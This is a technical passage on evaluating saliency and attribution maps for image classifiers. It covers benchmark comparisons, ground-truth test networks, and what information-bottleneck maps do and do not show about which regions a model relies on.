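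*Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) compared Grad-CAM, LRP, the hidden-layer bottleneck and InputIBA on two datasets, using retraining as well as insertion and deletion tests. The models being explained predict the subtype of a patient's leukaemia from many images of individual white blood cells.

| Dataset | Best after retraining | Best in insertion and deletion |
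|---|---|---|
| DeepAPL, 106 patients, two subtypes | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| AML, 242 patients and donors, four subtypes and healthy controls | Hidden-layer bottleneck | InputIBA and LRP |

LRP's retraining result on the second dataset is unclear, because a figure caption lists LRP among the best methods but the discussion describes it as similar to random. Sadafi and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere.

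Small patient numbers also limit what the retraining results can show. DeepAPL's test set, a fifth of the patients, has about 21 people, so one changed diagnosis moves the test accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. The original models averaged 65% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Always giving the more common diagnosis would be right for 68% of the patients, so there was little accuracy to lose. A retraining test should use a model that clearly beats this baseline and repeat the training several times for each amount removed.

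### Models with a known answer

All these tests would be easier to judge if we knew which pixels the model uses. Training a network on a dataset with a known rule doesn't guarantee that we know this, because the network may learn a different rule that works equally well. In an example from *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the relevant objects were in the centre and at the edge of each image, but the network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

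They therefore set the weights of a network by hand. It receives an image with several coloured patches, counts the pixels of each colour, and outputs the most common one. To recognise a colour, it calculates

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

where I_R, I_G and I_B are 1 if the pixel's red, green and blue values match the colour and 0 otherwise. C is 1 only if all three match. Every pixel of the predicted colour then counts equally for the decision, every pixel of a competing colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. The version they describe has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

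They compare a map with this answer by calculating precision, the share of the total score that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the average score of the relevant pixels after scaling. A method passes if its F1 score, which combines the two, is at least 0.5. The bottleneck, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations all pass when the test counts only evidence for the class. The bottleneck is the most accurate of the three, while extremal perturbations also include many irrelevant pixels. None of the three can show evidence against the class.

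Integrated Gradients fails with its usual black baseline but passes with the true background colour, a very dark grey, so a small error in the replacement colour can decide whether a method passes. Zhang and colleagues note that passing does not show that a method works on other models. A network that counts colours is also much simpler than a trained classifier, and their tests did not include transformers.

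The hand-built network can also be used to check the insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with the known answer, then by each of these tests. They did this for the network described above and for a version with extra channels that react to unfamiliar colours and disturb the output, as unfamiliar inputs can in a trained network. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and the known answer, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

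| Test | Without reaction to unfamiliar colours | With reaction to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion ranking had practically no relation to the truth with the extra channels, and it was a poor guide even without them. These correlations come from a small set of methods and an artificial network, so the exact values will not carry over to photographs. They are still a good reason not to choose between two methods based on a difference of a few thousandths in a removal test.

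Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, take a different approach that works with an ordinary trained network. They leave its weights unchanged and create image patches with a known effect on the output. For instance, they place two patches, A and B, on a background of random noise. They optimise patch A to activate class a, and patch B to activate class b without affecting class a. With Φ_a as the output for class a, patch B minimises

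loss for class b + [Φ_a(A and B) − Φ_a(A)]² + [Φ_a(B) − Φ_a(neither)]²

If both squared terms are close to zero, adding or removing patch B makes almost no difference to class a, whether or not patch A is present. A map for class a should therefore not highlight patch B. The table shows the average results of this test and three similar ones.

| Method | Score on a patch with no effect (lower is better) | Same regions for two classes, two patches (lower is better) | Same region for two classes, one patch (lower is better) | Equal treatment of redundant patches (higher is better) |
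|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 | 0.703 |

Maps from the bottleneck and extremal perturbations mostly leave out the patch with no effect, and they highlight the correct patch when we ask about the other class. But when only one patch is present, extremal perturbations often highlight it even for a class it does not affect, and the bottleneck does so to some extent. So a map for an unlikely class may just show the only striking object in the image. Checking the class probability with the mask applied is a sensible precaution.

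The negative correlations in the last column confirm a weakness we would expect from the objectives. Either patch alone is enough for the full class score, but when one gets a high score, the other tends to get a low one. Guided backpropagation appears best in this column, but it also gives high scores to the patch with no effect, so Khakzar and colleagues warn against reading this result without the others.

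The table's bottleneck results come from the last of the network's four groups of layers. At the second group, where Schulz and colleagues place the bottleneck in ResNet-50, the score on the patch with no effect rises from 0.211 to 0.311. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that only the final layer meets their requirements, but their scores for the third group are about as good, at 0.201 for the patch with no effect and 0.158 for the test with one patch. The third group also has a finer grid, so it is worth trying before the fourth.

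The optimisation only approximately ensures that a whole patch has no effect on the output, and removing half of a patch could still change the output. The images also consist mostly of noise, so a method that does well on them may do worse on photographs. The main advantage is that practitioners can build such patches for the model they want to explain, without a second model or annotations.

### Tests on newer models

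Most of these comparisons used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of vision transformer, and finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. It also finds that faithfulness correlation, a metric closely related to Sensitivity-n, distinguishes poorly between methods.

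*HiLRP* (2026) reports a worse result for faithfulness correlation, which was indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be calculated across 14 methods and ten architectures. This fits Reveal-IG's correlation of only 0.08, the best in its own comparison.

*HiLRP* proposes a version of LRP for vision transformers and judges methods by two other criteria: agreement with Shapley values, and conservation, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output. By these criteria, its method is the only one that remains valid on every type of network. But LRP is designed to conserve the output, so the conservation test is circular again. A map measured in bits would fail that test even if it were accurate, because bits do not add up to a class score.

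The earlier sections' comparisons of bottleneck methods on transformers and image-text models come from papers that each propose a new variant. A practitioner using a bottleneck method on a current model should therefore repeat at least the weight randomisation and the patch test on that model.

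## What a map allows one to say about what the model relies on

Even a map that passes these tests supports only some statements about the model. Schulz and colleagues claim that if a region of their map has zero bits, the network does not need it for the decision. In their photo of monkeys, the tree scores close to zero, and they take this as a guarantee that the network can do without it.

### What zero bits guarantees

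A position in the hidden layer scores exactly zero only if the mask is 0 in every channel, since any other mask value gives a positive KL term. The later layers then receive only noise from that position, drawn from the same distribution for every image. If the network still gives the class a high probability, it can reach the decision without information from that position.

Schulz and colleagues instead argue from the upper bound that if an overestimate of the information is zero, the true value must be zero too. The bound holds only on average, so the direct argument is safer for a single image. Both arguments also require a high class probability, so neither applies to a map that is empty because the trade-off weight was too large.

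In practice the scores are only close to zero. Ten fitting steps can lower a mask value to about 0.007. At that value, the average KL terms add up to 0.05 bits for a position with 512 channels, and to about 40 bits for all 784 positions. This is less than 0.001 bits per pixel on the map, but naming one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits. The 40 bits are an overestimate, and the network may be unable to use such a faint signal, but the guarantee does not rule out that it can. We can check this by setting the mask to exactly 0 wherever the score is low and running the network again.

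The guarantee also applies only to the replacement used in the fit. There, all zero-scored positions are replaced with noise together, while the others stay at their fitted mask values and may be partly noisy. Replacing only some of the zero-scored positions can give a different result.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a photo that ResNet50 labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels is enough for that label when all the others are set to zero. Restoring a few more pixels (they give the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changes the label to "eft", a young newt, and restoring the rest changes it back to "ladybug". An image classifier may therefore keep its decision when we remove two regions together but change it when we remove only one of them.

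Another limit is that a zero score at a hidden-layer position may not block all information about the pixels there, because other positions can also depend on them. In VGG-16, each position at conv4_1 depends on 60 × 60 pixels, and neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, so each pixel affects about 56 positions. Its information is blocked only if all of them score zero. If a block of 10 × 10 positions scores zero, it covers 80 × 80 pixels on the map, but positions outside the block still receive information about all of these pixels except about 28 × 28 in the middle. After a transformer's first attention layer, a zero score does not block a patch's pixels at all, because attention has mixed information from different positions.

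Schulz and colleagues caution that the network might still use information from a zero-scored area when no noise is present. This is likely when an image contains the same evidence twice.

### Sufficient regions and necessary regions

Suppose a photo shows two dogs. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.98 when both are visible, 0.95 when either is visible alone, and 0.02 when neither is. A fit that penalizes information may keep the left dog and replace the right one with noise, so the left dog scores high and the right one scores near zero. Either dog is unnecessary for the label while the other is visible. But the classifier still responds to the right dog despite its low score, and if the left dog is hidden, the label depends entirely on the right one.

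*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency and necessity relative to a reference distribution and a tolerance ε. A region is sufficient if keeping it and replacing the rest gives an average output within ε of the original. A region is necessary if replacing it and keeping the rest gives an average output within ε of the output when everything is replaced. With ε = 0.05, each dog alone is sufficient but not necessary, and the two together are sufficient and necessary.

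The paper reports the same pattern in brain scans, for a ResNet18 that detects haemorrhages. Masks fitted for sufficiency highlighted one or two haemorrhages per scan but never all of them, while masks fitted for necessity covered at least part of each one. A sufficient mask may therefore correctly show what is enough for the classifier's decision, yet mislead a doctor who uses it to look for bleeding, because it can leave out haemorrhages.

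Replacing a region that is necessary in this sense may not change the decision. In one scan, it lowered the output to about 0.64, the value the classifier gives for the average image. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would still report a haemorrhage.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed part of the image. For a classifier of smiling faces, the sufficient mask covered just the smile. When the researchers removed the smile and let a generative model complete the face, it consistently drew a new smile, so the region did not count as necessary. A larger mask that also covered the dimples and eyes did count as necessary, because half of the completed faces lacked a smile. As with the cow redrawn in the pasture, this may reflect what the generative model can infer rather than what the classifier uses.

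Philosophers of causation call the two-dog problem overdetermination. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) gives the example of two arsonists who drop matches in a forest. If either match is enough to burn the forest down, removing just one would not prevent the fire, so a simple "but for" test finds no cause. The paper uses Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation, in which the cause is the smallest set of events whose change would have prevented the outcome. Here that set contains both matches, and by convention each part of a cause also counts as a cause. By the same definition, both dogs in the photo are causes of the label, whichever one the mask keeps.

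Kelly and Chockler look for regions that are both sufficient and necessary, and call them complete. Hiding such a region also shows what the network needed it for. When the region was hidden in a photo of a colobus monkey, the label changed to "guenon", another monkey. The network needed the region to tell the two kinds of monkey apart, but it could recognise a monkey from the rest of the photo.

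The size of their regions also depends greatly on what counts as keeping the decision. The smallest sufficient sets their method found covered about 4% of the image on average, but these only had to preserve the top label. In one photo of a washbasin, keeping only such a set reduced the network's confidence from 0.6 to 0.04. Regions that were complete and also matched the original confidence covered about 53% of the image on average. Anyone who calls a region "enough" should therefore say whether it preserves the label or the confidence.

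### Searching for other sufficient regions

Most methods show a single mask, although several others may do as well, like the interchangeable inputs in the Boolean example. Shitole, Li and colleagues looked for such alternatives in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of VGG's confidence. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. With their widest search, 18% of the images had at least two such regions with no patch in common. (They also report an average of 1.87 separate regions per image, which does not fit these shares.)

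*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduces MultEx, which searches with a moving circular window instead of a fixed grid. It enlarges the window until the visible part of the image gets the original label, then removes unneeded pixels. On 3,923 ImageNet images and a ResNet50, MultEx found at least two separate regions for 48% of the images when each region had to preserve 90% of the confidence, and for 92% when each only had to preserve the label. With the 90% requirement, the grid search found at least two for only 30%. The number of regions a search finds is therefore closer to a minimum than to the true number.

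Finding alternative regions that each support the same label can reveal errors that a single map would not show. In a photo of a tennis player, MultEx found three small regions that were each enough for the network to predict "racket". Two contained part of the racket, but the third showed part of the player's shorts, and the network was slightly more confident on it than on the others (0.25 against 0.23).

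Repeated fits can reveal alternatives, as in the example of the two sheep. But agreement between fits is weak evidence that no alternative exists, because every fit starts from the same open mask and may follow the same path. Chockler and colleagues similarly object that rerunning LIME and SHAP in the hope of different results is unsystematic.

We learn more by testing the rest of the image. We replace the region from the first map, run the network on what remains, and fit a new mask there for the same class. If the new mask preserves the class, we have a second region that doesn't overlap the first. We can repeat this until the network no longer recognises the class in what remains. The removed regions together are then necessary under that replacement, although a smaller necessary region may exist.

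The 2024 paper *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* combines all the alternative sufficient regions into one score per pixel. A pixel has zero "sufficient responsibility" only if no minimal sufficient region contains it, so both dogs would get positive scores. Exact responsibility is intractable to compute, so practical tools estimate it. Even a true zero would not mean that the network ignores the pixel. Kelly and Chockler add pixels with very low or zero estimated responsibility when they need to lower the network's confidence.

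### Comparing bits between images and models

Schulz and colleagues describe bits as an absolute frame of reference for comparing regions, images and models. Like the scores from tolerated noise, bits stay the same when we rescale the weights of neighbouring layers without changing the output, because the method standardises every activation. However, other choices do change the number of bits.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the bits |
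|---|---|---|
| Trade-off weight | From 0.1/k to 10/k on ResNet-50 | Average score falls by a factor of 5, while accuracy stays above 96% |
| Images used to estimate the noise | An activation lies 2 standard deviations above the mean of all images but only 0.5 above the mean of dog photos | 1.18 bits or 0.50 bits at a mask value of 0.5 |
| Layer | The same 192 bits at one position in a 28 × 28 or a 14 × 14 grid | 3 bits per pixel or 0.75 |
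| Looseness of the bound | A copy of every channel, with the outgoing weights halved | Twice as many bits at the same mask values |

The last example is the most serious problem for comparisons between models. The two networks compute the same function, so they rely on the same regions, but the one with duplicate channels appears to use more information. A new fit might choose lower mask values for it, since averaging two copies reduces the noise, but the totals need not match. Zhang and colleagues add that enlarging a hidden layer's map and combining its channels only approximates the information in the pixels.

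We can't easily correct for the looseness by calculating the true mutual information. According to Goldfeld and colleagues, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. In one of their examples, keeping the error below about 0.8 required 4 billion samples in theory. They found that 4 million were enough in practice, but their networks were far smaller than an image classifier.

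Mutual information is an average over images, so even an exact calculation would not give a unique number of bits for one image. For the normally distributed activation r with a mask value of 0.5, the exact KL terms were 0.14 bits at r = 0 and 1.58 bits at r = 2. If we instead measure how much knowing r reduces the uncertainty about the noisy value, we get 0.50 bits for both images. Averaged over all images, both measures equal the mutual information.

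Comparisons of values are most defensible within one map. Between images, they require the same model, layer, noise statistics and trade-off weight, and even then a higher value may only reflect more unusual activations. To find out whether two models rely equally on a region, we should remove it from the input of both and compare how their outputs change.

### Evidence for and against a class

A map in bits also doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the class probability, because KL terms cannot be negative. Suppose a photo shows a dog and a cat, and the cat lowers the probability of "dog". If we fit a map for "dog", the cat gets a low score, because replacing it with noise both saves information and raises the probability of "dog". The cat then looks the same on the map as irrelevant grass. The unusually high accuracy of the per-image fit suggests that this is common.

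Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) can have the opposite problem, because it also penalises a rise in the class score and so has to keep the cat as well as the dog. Evidence against the class may therefore get low relevance in a bottleneck map and high relevance in an RDE map.

Replacing just the cat and checking whether the score for "dog" rises usually reveals the sign. But the sign may depend on what else is visible. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photo, the network's confidence for a complete region was about 0.76. Adding further pixels lowered it to the original 0.6, although the network also classified those pixels as a washbasin when they were shown alone.

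### Information present and information used

The bits on a map measure how much information about an activation gets through the noise, and the later layers may use less than that. Suppose an activation is either +1 or −1, and the next layer uses only its sign. For the sign to be recovered correctly 99% of the time, the mask value has to be about 0.7. The KL term is then 1.43 bits, although a sign never contains more than 1 bit. The surplus comes from sending a two-valued signal through a channel with Gaussian noise.

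In the bottleneck's favour, the fit removes information that the network does not use. If a layer stores the colour of an object but no later layer reads it, a decoder could still recover the colour, whereas the bottleneck could replace it with noise without harming the prediction. Adding noise is also an intervention on the network, which a causal claim requires. But the fit tests only one combined intervention, so we cannot infer from a single region's score what would happen if we changed that region alone. As the example of the two dogs shows, a region can score zero even though the network uses it.

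Causal definitions make the difference explicit. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) uses two probabilities from the work of Judea Pearl:

necessity = P(the decision would fail without the region, given that both are present)

sufficiency = P(adding the region would produce the decision, given that both are absent)

Each probability compares the same case with and without the region. Mutual information does not include this comparison, so a region can carry a lot of information about the label across a dataset without affecting the model. Under Pearl's definitions, a necessary cause may not be sufficient, so necessity and sufficiency need separate tests.

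*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests the necessity and sufficiency of a single feature. To test necessity, we change only that feature and count how often the decision changes. To test sufficiency, we hold it fixed, vary everything else, and check how much harder it becomes to change the decision. We can also paste an image region into photos that don't show the class, which is closer to Pearl's definition of sufficiency. Kelly and Chockler's framework allows this because another image can serve as the replacement.

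These tests on a single image cannot show that a model ignores a feature in general. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that every feature is either necessary for the decision on at least one input or redundant for the whole model. One input on which the feature matters refutes the claim that the model ignores it, but confirming the claim requires a proof covering all inputs.

### Reading the map of the monkeys

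If the class probability is high with the fitted noise switched on, we can say from the map of the monkeys that the information the mask let through is enough for VGG-16 to predict the class. If the probability stays high after we set the mask to exactly 0 at the tree's positions, we can also say that the network does not need information from those positions when the rest of the mask stays as fitted.

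The 3 bits per pixel on the monkeys' faces are not bits about the label, since they correspond to 192 bits for a single position at conv4_1. Stronger statements about the photo require further tests:

| Statement | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The network does not need the tree's pixels | Replace the tree in the photo itself, using several kinds of filling |
| The network does not respond to the tree in this photo | Replace the tree with the faces visible and with them hidden, and compare the class scores as well as the labels |
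| The network needs the faces | Hide all the faces and keep everything else |
| The network needs every face | Hide one face at a time |
| The faces are evidence for the predicted class | Hide them and check whether the class score falls |
| One face matters more than another | Hide each in turn and compare the changes in the score |
| Another network relies less on the faces | Hide the same faces for both networks |
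| The network generally recognises monkeys by their faces | Repeat the tests on many photos, including monkeys seen from behind |

Suppose hiding all the faces lowers the class probability only from 0.95 to 0.90. The map may still be correct, because the faces can be enough for the decision without being necessary. Fitting a new map to the photo with the faces hidden would show what else the network can use, such as the fur or the tails.
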